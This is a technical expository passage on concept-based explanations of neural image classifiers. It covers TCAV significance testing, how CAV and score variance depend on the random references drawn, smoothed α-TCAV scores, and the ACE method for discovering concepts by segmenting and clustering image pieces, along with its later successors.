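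The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a concept's 500 scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the scores of shuffled CAVs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The t-test gives t = 45, which is highly significant. But 60% of the shuffled CAVs score at least 0.2 away from 0.5, so the permutation test gives p = 0.6, which is not significant.

The permutation test did not remove all the positives. For textures and sharks, it lowered the rate from 100% to 60% with TCAV's sensitivities, and from 93% to 13% with a measure that takes a finite step along the CAV. These rates come from few tests, and Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network uses texture for sharks or colour for aprons. If it does, some of the "false" positives are true. The shared concept images are still a good reason not to rely on the t-test alone.

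Other users compare a concept's score with the scores of random concepts instead of with the fixed value 0.5. In PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial on a text classifier, the effect of mentions of music on positive sentiment does not differ significantly from that of concepts made of random texts. Madsen and colleagues compared with 50 random concepts and replaced the t-test with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, because their scores were clearly not normally distributed. A comparison with random concepts is a fairer standard, but it has to account for how widely the scores of individual random concepts vary, not just their average.

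### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, with mostly unsurprising results. Among the concepts they tried, red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". "Female" was also highly relevant to "apron", which suggests that the network had learned a social bias from its training images.

At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but its CAVs failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* repeats the analysis on Inception V3 with 10 random sets of 50 images, and "dotted" fails there too. But when Pfau and colleagues reconstructed two of the original experiments on GoogLeNet, every concept passed the t-test at every layer they examined. Whether the test filters anything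 out therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

These results are sensible, but they are weak evidence that the method is right. People already expect stripes to matter for zebras, and a method that only detected what zebra photographs contain would give the same ranking.

The high score for "arms" in the dumbbell result has some independent support. Other researchers had earlier generated pictures to strongly activate the network's "dumbbell" output, and saw an arm attached to the weight. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement with intuition, although Kim and colleagues knew of the earlier finding.

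In another small test, they made images that the network wrongly classified as zebras. Some were essentially noise, and others were photographs of something else with changes too small to see. The scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, so the score depends on more than the predicted class.

### The caption experiment

The strongest evidence in the original work comes from the four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, the same networks whose saliency maps misled the Mechanical Turk workers. Their training captions had different amounts of noise, and a network gains more by learning from the picture when the captions are noisier.

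Kim and colleagues made one CAV for the picture, using images of the class, and one for the caption, using images in which they kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels. They then compared the TCAV scores with each network's accuracy on images without captions, which served as an approximate ground truth.

For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions increased with the noise, and so did the score for the picture concept. The cucumber result is more informative, because a bias that favoured pictures in every network would explain the high scores for cabs, but not scores that vary with accuracy.

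The main weakness is the use of accuracy without captions as a stand-in for the true answer. This accuracy shows whether the picture is sufficient for the network, not whether the picture matters more than the caption. Suppose a network adds 1 to a class's logit when the picture shows that class and 3 when the caption names it. Without captions, the correct class gets 1 and the others get 0, so the network makes no mistakes and would be judged to rely on pictures. But if a picture of a cab has the caption "zebra", the logit is 3 for zebra and 1 for cab, so the network predicts "zebra". Testing on images with contradictory captions would have distinguished this network from one that relies more on pictures.

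The comparison is also small. Kim and colleagues show scores for cabs and cucumbers but not for zebras, which leaves eight combinations of network and class, and they give no numerical measure of how well the scores match the accuracies. The two concepts are easy to tell apart, since one is printed text and the other is the rest of the image. Success with them does not imply success with stripes and zigzags, or with two overlapping signs of a disease. The picture CAV also comes from images of the class itself. For cabs, a step along it makes an activation more like that of a typical cab, which should raise the "cab" logit in almost any accurate network.

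The experiment is therefore good evidence that TCAV scores can track a large change in what a network relies on, but weak evidence that they measure how much a concept matters. It does not test whether the sensitivities are correct for individual images.

Pfau and colleagues tested individual images by changing the concept directly. They raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes before training, so that a network could use contrast as a shortcut. After training, they changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then checked, for pairs of images, whether the image with the higher concept sensitivity also had the larger change in prediction.

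At the layer in their main results, TCAV's sensitivities ordered 45% of the pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. At three later layers, reported in their appendix, TCAV ordered between 68% and 70% correctly. The finite-step measure ordered between 83% and 92% correctly across the four layers. On a second dataset, where they changed the texture of clothes, the figures were 53% for TCAV and 64% for the finite-step measure.

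This is harder than the task Kim and colleagues designed the TCAV score for. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, and a method can get most signs right while ordering the sizes badly. But an analyst who wants to know which images' predictions depend on a shortcut needs the sizes, which TCAV's sensitivities do not predict at some layers.

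## How far the score depends on the random examples drawn

Two runs of a TCAV analysis can disagree even when the network, layer, concept images and class are the same. Each run draws its own random references and so produces a slightly different CAV, and a small change in the CAV's direction can change the sign of some concept sensitivities. Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of an analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Depending on the run, the analyst might conclude that the concept favours the class or that it has no consistent effect. They studied how this variation changes with N, the number of random references per run.

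### The direction settles down

The variance of the CAV is easiest to calculate when the CAV is the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. If the concept set is fixed, only μ₋ changes between runs. It is an average of N independent activations, so its variance on each axis is the variance of a single activation divided by N. The total variance is the sum over the axes. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, single activations have variances of 2 and 1 on the two axes, so the total is 3/N, which is 0.06 with 50 random examples and 0.006 with 500.

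The variance of the concept sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the sensitivity is a sum of the CAV's entries weighted by the gradient. For a gradient g and a covariance matrix Σ of the reference activations, the variance is g · Σg / N. With g = (1, 2) and the matrix from the example, [[2, 1], [1, 1]], this is 10/N. The true sensitivity is 1, and the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.45 with 50 references and 0.14 with 500.

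Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, and they give a similar result for the SVM. In the logistic case, they assume that the references surround the average concept activation, that extreme activations are rare, and that the CAV converges to some limit as N grows. The gap between the CAV and that limit follows a roughly normal distribution whose covariance shrinks as 1/N. This result applies when N is very large. The rate may not hold at ordinary sample sizes, because a layer can have far more axes than an analyst has references.

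They tested it with N between 10 and 300 on four kinds of data:

- Images: ResNet50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".
- Tables: a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, with the concepts "male" and "female".
- Text: a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, and the newer model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, both on film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts.
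- Images combined with text: the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. For CLIP, the similarity between a zebra photograph and the phrase "a photo of a zebra" took the place of the logit.

For each N they computed 50 CAVs with fresh references, measured how much these varied, and repeated the procedure ten times. They report that the variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N throughout, while the variance of the TCAV score levelled off in most settings.

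The curves they fitted to the results, of the form a/N + b, show that the choice of method also matters. These are the values of the curves for one layer of the BERT classifier:

| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| SVM | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
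| Difference of means | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Using thirty times as many references should cut the variance of the CAV to a thirtieth. It does so for the difference of means, but for the SVM the variance only halves. Some of the remaining variance may come from randomness in the SVM's training, which extra references do not remove. The score's variation stops shrinking with the two classifiers, whose CAVs still vary at N = 300, but keeps shrinking with the difference of means. At this layer, the variation in the score therefore seems to come at least partly from variation in the CAV's direction.

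That cannot be the whole explanation. In the first layer of the income network, the fitted standard deviation of the score was still 0.16 at N = 300 with the difference of means. The image scores varied much less. In one layer of ResNet50, the standard deviation fell from 0.07 to 0.04 with logistic regression.

All these figures are for a fixed concept set, and the concept images are a sample too. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random, in which case the covariance of the difference of means is

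Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of concept and reference examples and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of their activations. Suppose the two covariances are equal and the analyst has 50 examples of each kind. Even an unlimited supply of references would then only halve the variance, because the term for the concept images stays where it was. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples, and the CAVs became steadier as it grew. *ICON decomposition*, a method for auditing the concepts a network relies on, comes with a similar warning: according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), small changes to a concept's examples can shift its importance score substantially.

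### Why the sign can remain a coin flip

A steadier CAV does not guarantee a steadier score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose the "zebra" logit for a photograph depends only on brightness, with gradient (0, 1). The true concept direction in the example is (1, 0), so the true sensitivity is zero. The estimated CAV always has a small brightness component by chance, positive or negative, and the estimated sensitivity equals that component. Its standard deviation is 0.14 with 50 references and 0.014 with 5,000, but in both cases the sign is positive in half of the runs. The photograph therefore counts as 1 or 0 with equal probability. The variance of this value is 0.25 however many references the analyst uses, which is the maximum for a variable between 0 and 1.

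Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero, and they believe these points are the main reason the variance of the score levels off. All inputs share the same CAV, so the signs of the borderline points' sensitivities tend to change together. With a linear head, all the signs flip at once, as they did for the SVM's "necktie" CAVs. Averaging over a whole class therefore reduces the variance less than it would if the signs changed independently. The average of a hundred independent coin flips, for example, has a variance of only 0.0025.

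The coin flip requires a sensitivity of exactly zero and a nonzero gradient. If the gradient is zero, the sensitivity is zero for every CAV and the vote never changes. If the sensitivity is only close to zero, the vote eventually settles, though this can take a very large N. Let μ be the true sensitivity and σ²/N the variance of its estimate. If the estimate is normally distributed, its sign is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For μ/σ = 0.01, this probability is 51% with 10 references, 57% with 300 and 84% with 10,000. A curve that is flat between 10 and 300 references may therefore still fall at larger N.

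### Averaging over runs

Kim and colleagues already dealt with unstable scores by repeating the analysis and averaging the results. If the scores of s independent runs each have variance V, their average has variance V/s, as with any independent quantities. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images by dividing 2,000 random examples among different numbers of runs, and the variance of the average fell as the number of runs rose.

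For a stable CAV, for example to correct a network's reliance on a shortcut, they recommend using the difference of means with as many references as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend many runs with a modest number of references each. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs increased the running time by a factor of about 1.5.

Schnoor and colleagues object to splitting the examples across runs. With a fixed total, more runs leave fewer examples for each, which makes every CAV noisier and each input's contribution to the score more random than necessary. They propose computing one CAV from all the examples and changing how each input counts toward the score.

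### A smooth vote

In ordinary TCAV, an input's vote is 1 if its estimated sensitivity S is positive and 0 otherwise. In α-TCAV, the vote is Φ(αS), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 at S = 0, and is steeper for larger α. The class score is the average vote in both methods. As α approaches zero, every vote approaches 0.5 and the score carries no information. As α grows without limit, the vote again jumps from 0 to 1 at S = 0, so the score becomes the ordinary TCAV score.

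Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of α. Both come from the model above, in which S is normally distributed around μ with variance σ²/N, except that N now counts all the examples behind the CAV. The first value is

α† = √N/σ.

Since σ/√N is the standard error of S, the product α†S is the number of standard errors by which S differs from zero. An analyst with no prior view about μ who observes S should assign probability Φ(α†S) to the true sensitivity being positive. If S is half a standard error above zero, the vote is 0.69, whereas ordinary TCAV would count 1.

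The other value is

α* = √N / (σ√(s − 1)),

which gives the same score on average as splitting the examples among s runs and averaging the results. It makes the vote flatter than α† whenever s is larger than 2. For s = 5 it is half as steep, and an input half a standard error above zero gets a vote of 0.60.

The noise in the CAV affects some inputs' gradients more than others, so a single value of σ does not suit a whole class. Schnoor and colleagues therefore calculate a standard error τ for each input, with τ² = g · Cg, where g is the input's gradient and C is the covariance of the CAV. The vote is then Φ(κS/τ), with κ = 1 in place of α† and κ = 1/√(s − 1) in place of α*. An input with a gradient of zero gets a vote of 0.5.

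The difference of means lets the analyst do this calculation without a large covariance matrix. The analyst takes the dot product of g with each example's activation, which gives one number per example. S is the difference between the two sets' average dot products, and τ is the usual standard error of that difference.

Suppose the stripes example has 50 concept images and 50 references, with the same covariance matrix for both sets, and the class consists of two photographs. Photograph A has the gradient (1, 2), so its true sensitivity is 1 and τ² = 10/50 + 10/50 = 0.4. Photograph B has the gradient (0, 1), so its true sensitivity is 0 and τ² = 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Two runs might give these results:

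| Estimated CAV | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B | TCAV score | Smooth score, κ = 1 | Smooth score, κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The two CAVs are similar, but the TCAV score falls by half because B changes sign. The smooth scores differ by 0.22 and 0.13.

For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the smooth vote varies less than the ordinary vote but is still random. With κ = 1, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or 0.083, instead of 0.25. Like the ordinary vote's variance, this is the same at every sample size, because the smooth vote becomes steeper as the estimate improves. With κ = 1/2, the variance is 0.032, compared with 0.05 for the average of five ordinary votes. The smooth vote would settle at 0.5 only if α stayed fixed as N grew.

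The recommended score shows how sure the analyst can be of the signs of the sensitivities, given the noise in the CAV. It does not measure how large an influence is. With enough examples, even a tiny positive sensitivity is many standard errors above zero, so its vote is close to 1.

### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tried the method on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They took activations from a ResNet18 pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained a nonlinear head on top. They tested ten attributes against ten species, using 40, 160 or 400 examples in total, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In each setting they drew the examples 250 times and computed difference-of-means CAVs. For the averaged score, they split each draw into five equal batches.

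The α* score stayed close to the average over five batches and had the lowest variance of the four methods, while ordinary TCAV with a single CAV had the highest. The variance of the CAV along the gradients fell approximately as 1/N. On the bird data, the variance of the class scores also fell for all four methods, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts.

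They also compared the vote for each photograph with the sign given by a reference CAV, computed from a separate, larger set of examples. They left out photographs whose reference sign was uncertain. They measured agreement with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the vote and the reference sign, with the sign coded as 1 or 0. A perfect method scores 0, and a constant vote of 0.5 scores 0.25.

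The better setting depended on how they built the reference. When they contrasted all birds that had the attribute with all birds that lacked it, α† had the best Brier score overall. But some species have an attribute more often than others, so this direction may partly represent species. They built a second reference by making the contrast within each species and averaging the results. With this reference, α* was generally more robust. For some of the smooth scores, the error in the class score grew slightly with more examples, because the CAV was converging on the direction that mixed attribute and species.

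### When to split the examples

Wenkmann and Garreau base their advice for scores on the assumption that the variance of a single run no longer depends on N. This is correct for a neutral input. For an input with a clear sign, splitting can do harm. The following figures, calculated from the normal model, are for a single input and three ways to use 2,000 references with a fixed concept set:

| Division of the references | Average vote, μ/σ = 0 | Standard deviation | Average vote, μ/σ = 0.1 | Standard deviation |
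|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 20 runs of 100 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 200 runs of 10 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

Splitting the references into many small runs clearly helps for the neutral input. For the input with a small positive sensitivity, a single run with all the references gets the sign right almost every time, while 200 small runs average to a reproducible 0.62. The 0.62 is a precise estimate of how often a CAV with ten references gets the sign right, which is not what the analyst wanted to know. If the variance of a single score falls as 1/N, splitting gains nothing, because averaging s runs with N/s references each gives the same variance as one run with N.

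Schnoor and colleagues prove a stronger result in favour of pooling. Given the CAV from all the examples, the score with κ = 1/√(s − 1) is the expected value of the average over s batches. The batch average therefore has the same mean, and its variance is never lower, because dividing the examples randomly into batches can only add variation. The proof requires normally distributed CAVs with a known covariance, and a pooled CAV equal to the average of the batch CAVs. The difference of means meets the last condition exactly when the batches are equal in size. An SVM need not meet it, and its covariance is harder to obtain. Even with the difference of means, the guarantee is no longer exact in practice, because the covariance has to be estimated from the examples.

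With the difference of means, the case for pooling the random examples is therefore stronger than the case for averaging over runs. With a classifier, averaging is simpler and needs no model of the noise, but each run should use as many random examples as is practical. The assumption of a fixed total is often artificial, because random photographs are easy to obtain, as Wenkmann and Garreau point out, and the limit is usually computing time.

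### What more runs do to the t-test

The same small deviation from 0.5 can be insignificant after 10 runs but highly significant after 500, and the analyst chooses the number of runs.

A significant result therefore shows that the expected score, over new draws of the references, is not exactly 0.5 for this concept set, this layer and this N. Few concepts will have an expected score of exactly 0.5, so a result that is not significant may only mean that the analyst drew too few sets of references. The result also depends on N. With a linear head, for instance, a concept with a weak positive influence gets a score of 1 more often when N is larger, because each CAV is more precise.

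The t-test also treats the runs as independent, but the number of random images limits how many independent runs are possible. Fifty sets of 300 images from a pool of 1,000 use each image 15 times on average. If the images in the pool are unusually bright, every run shares that bias, and more runs from the same pool cannot reveal it.

Replacing 0.5 with a control group does not solve the problem, because if both groups are large enough, a t-test will still find a trivial difference between their averages significant. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a version of the test in which the analyst also scores pairs of random concepts and applies a t-test to the two groups of scores. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) likewise compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors.

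In the permutation test of Pfau and colleagues, by contrast, more shuffles estimate the p-value more precisely but do not push it towards zero. If 20% of all possible shuffles give a score as extreme as the concept's, the p-value will be close to 0.2 after 500 shuffles and closer still after 50,000.

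## Finding concepts by cutting up images and clustering the pieces

TCAV requires a person to choose each concept and find pictures of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that automates this work. ACE cuts photographs of a class into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and uses each group as a concept set for TCAV. For "police van", the most important groups included tyres and police logos.

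### From photographs to clusters

ACE needs a trained classifier and a small set of photographs of one class. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3 for 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used 50 training photographs per class.

The first step divides each photograph into segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. ACE runs SLIC three times per photograph, to get 15, 50 and 80 segments, for a total of 145 per photograph and 7,250 per class. Small segments should capture colours and textures, and larger ones should capture parts of objects or whole ones. This segmentation works if every concept fills a patch of fairly uniform colour at one of the three sizes. Neural networks could segment images more accurately, but Ghorbani and colleagues preferred SLIC because it is fast and lets them set the number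 of segments.

ACE then enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, without preserving its proportions, and fills the space around it with grey. A square segment that covers 1/80 of a photograph becomes about nine times as wide and as high (√80 ≈ 8.9). ACE therefore relies on the classifier responding to the enlarged patch much as it would to the same patch in the original photograph.

ACE runs each enlarged segment through the network up to a late layer, "mixed_8", and treats two segments as similar if the straight-line distance between their activations is small. Earlier research had found that such distances match human judgements of similarity for networks trained on ImageNet, but they may not for a classifier trained on a small or specialised dataset. The choice of layer matters, as it does with supplied concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues chose "mixed_8" as the best compromise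 between grouping textures and grouping objects.

ACE forms the groups with k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. ACE sets k to 25 and keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain.

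It also discards clusters that seem unrepresentative of the class, on the assumption that whatever matters for a class appears often. It keeps a cluster that has segments from more than half of the photographs, more than 50 segments from more than a quarter of the photographs, or more than 100 segments in total. (These counts must be from before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards.) For police vans, for example, this should remove grass that appears in a single photograph but keep asphalt.

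Finally, ACE computes a CAV and a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using random images as references. A person still has to name the clusters, as Gupta and Narayanan point out.

### Tests with people and with the network

Ghorbani and colleagues first checked whether the segments in a cluster belong together. They showed 30 people six images at a time and asked which one did not fit. People chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset, with 15 questions of each kind. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The high score for ACE is partly due to the trimming, which keeps only the most typical segments. The test was also too easy to show whether ACE's concepts are as coherent as hand-labelled ones, since both scores were close to 100%.

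In another test, 30 people chose the more meaningful of two sets of four segments, one from a single cluster and the other selected at random from the same class. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they could have done so just by noticing that its four segments looked alike. They also described their choice in one word, which is a better test of meaning. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they agreed on the general subject but not on which aspect of it the cluster represented.

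Two further experiments tested how much the network's accuracy depends on the concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Adding the top five concepts restored about 80% of the network's original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also tried random and reversed orders, which controls for the number of concepts but not for the area they cover. If the top concepts cover most of the object, removing them should lower accuracy regardless of what the network has learned about the parts.

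In the other experiment, they made 100 images per class by pasting examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of them correctly for 20 of the classes, including zebras and ocean liners, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Ghorbani and colleagues give the rate for guessing as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. For many classes, then, a few characteristic pieces are enough, even out of their normal arrangement. This fits other evidence that such networks rely heavily on texture. For the remaining classes, the network classified at most 40% of the images correctly, so it may need the shape of the whole object or concepts outside the top four.

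### Grey borders and lost scale

Enlarged segments on a grey background look unlike anything in the training data, and *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) argues that a network trained on complex scenes may respond to such isolated crops in unusual ways. Enlarging also removes information about size. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* gives the example of factory inspection, where a hole may be normal at one size and a defect at another. Its method cuts images into squares, keeps those that a heatmap marks as important, and repeats each one at its original scale until it fills the input.

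Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the grey filling in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Their method, HU-MCD, avoids the filling by sending a mask through the network along with the image. After the first convolutional layer, the network keeps only values that depend on pixels inside the segment. The paper's supplement compares this masking with filling the surroundings with grey at the original scale and with cropping and enlarging the segment as ACE does. For each approach, the researchers added and removed concepts in order of importance and tracked the network's accuracy. Masking ranked the concepts more accurately than either alternative.

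The two grey versions performed about equally well, so the experiment does not show that enlarging segments does extra harm. However, a small segment at its original scale is surrounded by far more grey than an enlarged one, which could offset the benefit of preserving its size.

The grey can also distort the CAV. If the references are whole photographs, the concept images differ from them in their grey borders as well as in the concept, so the CAV points partly towards grey borders. All clusters have these borders, so the error would affect all their scores. SPACE reduces this risk by preparing the references in the same way as the concept images.

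### What a segment can contain

SLIC uses only the colours and positions of pixels, so it can put a dark tyre and the shadow beneath it into one segment even if the network distinguishes them clearly. It can also split an object that the network treats as a unit. Its borders tend to follow sharp changes in brightness, which is a problem when the concept is itself an edge. SPACE gives the example of a bend or curve on a metal part, which can end up on the border between two segments and lose its surroundings.

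Two user studies suggest that these problems, together with errors in clustering, make many of ACE's concepts hard to recognise. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted, along with five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to and which concepts they could recognise. *ConEx* repeats the design with 58 people and a different successor to ACE. Both studies included MCD, which highlights coarse blocks because it works with positions in the network's activation grid instead of image segments.

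| Method | Correct choices, 41 people | Recognisable concepts, 41 people | Correct choices, 58 people | Recognisable concepts, 58 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 34% | 62% |
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | – | – |
| ConEx | – | – | 72% | 70% |

People recognised only about half of ACE's concepts, compared with 95.6% in the original test. The question was harder because the alternatives were other concepts from the same class instead of random pieces. Guessing one concept would be correct 20% of the time, but people could select up to three. The gap between ACE's scores of 43% and 58% also shows how much the result depends on the classes and participants. Neither study isolates the effect of SLIC, because the successors also changed the clustering and the treatment of the surroundings.

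Some concepts, such as the number of animals in a picture, the symmetry of a face, or a rider being above a horse, do not correspond to any segment. A person could collect pictures that show such a concept and test it with TCAV, but ACE would cut each picture into pieces that no longer show it. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only concepts that are groups of pixels. The pasted images come closest to measuring what this leaves out, because they keep the pieces but destroy the arrangement. The drop in accuracy in many classes is consistent with a missing concept of this kind, though the blank background could also cause it.

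### The number of clusters and the rare concepts

K-means always returns the number of clusters the analyst requested. Suppose six segments have activations of 0 and 1 (sky), 4 and 5 (fur), and 20 and 21 (wheels) on a single axis. With k = 3, the best grouping matches the three kinds of segment. With k = 2, it combines sky and fur, because they are closer to each other than to the wheels. With k = 4, it splits one of the pairs into two separate concepts.

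ACE sometimes splits concepts. In one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or they should be one concept. Grobrügge and colleagues estimated how common such duplicates are by counting only the recognisable concepts that a participant described differently from the others in the same question. This lowered the share of concepts counted as recognisable from 46% to 38% for ACE and from 67% to 61% for HU-MCD.

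Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters because setting that number and filtering afterwards gave the best results. They also tried an algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself, and it typically found between 30 and 70. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran ACE on GoogLeNet for 143 classes with only 10 clusters per class, and obtained 1,211 concepts. They had to group these concepts again to make them manageable. Many of the concepts for "tiger cat" looked like random patches with no common theme. Some photographs labelled "tiger cat" actually showed tigers, so the confusion may lie in the data or the network as well as in ACE.

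HU-MCD sets the number of clusters for each class to the average number of segments per image. For the ten classes that Grobrügge and colleagues studied, the number ranged from 11 for "airliner" to 20 for "police van". This is less arbitrary than using the same number for every class, but the number depends on how finely the segmentation algorithm divides an image, not on how many concepts the network uses.

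Whatever the number of clusters, ACE is poorly suited to finding concepts that appear in only a small part of a class. For example, the timestamp that Pahde and colleagues planted as a shortcut was on only 1% of the melanoma pictures. A random sample of 50 such pictures would contain no timestamp about 60% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. If one or two did appear, their segments would be too few to form a cluster that passes ACE's filters. A larger sample would be more likely to include the timestamp, but the cluster would still fail the filters because the timestamp would appear in far fewer than a quarter of the pictures.

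The later methods also discard rare concepts. HU-MCD starts with 400 photographs per class and keeps clusters of more than 50 segments, so it would miss a concept that appears once in each of 40 photographs. ConEx requires a concept to appear in at least 15% of a class's images.

ACE does not report how much of the network's behaviour is lost in all this filtering. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be insufficient to explain the predictions. They propose a completeness score, which measures how accurately the rest of the network can classify images from the concepts alone:

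completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

If the network is 80% accurate, guessing gives 10% and predicting from the concepts gives 45%, the completeness is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. HU-MCD instead bases its measure on how much of the final layer's weights for a class its concepts cover. The values ranged from 0.65 for "airliner", the class with the fewest clusters, to 0.79 for "police van", the class with the most.

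### What ACE inherits from TCAV

ACE ranks its clusters by TCAV scores, so it inherits their dependence on the random references and their indifference to the size of an effect. Like "yellow" in the taxi example, a concept can also score 0.5 although the network relies on it. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a class when exactly one of two concepts is present. One head that does this is

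h(a) = a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The slope along the first concept is 1 − 2a₂. For inputs of the class with only the first concept, this is 1, and for those with only the second, it is −1. If the two kinds are equally common, the first concept scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does the second. ACE would rank both as unimportant, even though together they determine the prediction.

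Another weakness is that ACE cuts its concept images from photographs of the class it is explaining and compares them with random images. A CAV for "tyre" made from photographs of police vans may therefore point partly towards police vans in general. That would inflate its score, as with the picture concept for cabs in the caption experiment. One way to check is to compute a second CAV from tyres on other vehicles.

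There is some evidence that the scores filter out bad clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues found a few incoherent concepts, but none was among the five most important in any of the 100 classes. Evidence on the ranking itself is less favourable. When Grobrügge and colleagues revealed concepts one by one on a blank image, starting with the most important, ACE's order was hardly better than a random one. They tracked accuracy against the share of the image that was visible, which removes the advantage of large concepts. They also used a different network, ResNet50, and only ten classes. HU-MCD had an advantage over ACE because it ordered the concepts separately for each image, while ACE's TCAV scores give one order for the whole class.

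ACE did better in the tests for ConEx, which measured average performance as concepts were added in order of importance. On ResNet50, ACE scored 44.9, compared with 43.7 for a method based on factorising activations, 48.2 for MCD and 51.2 for ConEx. ACE's ranking thus seems to contain useful information, but less than rankings computed for individual images.

### Replacing superpixels with a trained segmentation model

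The most common change since 2023 has been to replace SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts. SAM's training data included outlines drawn by people, so its segments tend to match things that people recognise. *SegDiscover* (2022), which predates SAM, clusters SLIC-style segments and then trains a segmentation network to predict the cluster labels on whole images, which can smooth out errors in the original borders.

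*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to explain a network's predictions on single images. It treats each segment as a concept and estimates its contribution by hiding different combinations of segments. Running the original network on every combination would take more than a day per image, so for each image the method trains a small substitute model that shares the network's last layer. On ImageNet, the average score as segments were revealed in order of importance was 83.4, compared with 76.6 for the best superpixel method. When segments were removed instead, where lower is better, the scores were 23.8 and 25.3.

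Six graduate students also compared the explanations for 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they preferred the SAM-based explanation for 137 of these. But the methods differed in how they scored segments as well as how they drew them, so better segmentation may not fully explain the preference. Sun and colleagues do not group segments across images, so their method gives a list of important regions in one image rather than a concept for a class.

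HU-MCD groups the segments and represents each group by several directions instead of one. In the study with 41 people, its concepts were much easier to recognise than ACE's. This is partly due to SAM, which was trained on human outlines and so should produce segments that humans can name. The network under study may not divide images in the same way. The accuracy test, in which HU-MCD's ranking also outperformed ACE's, supports the method more directly.

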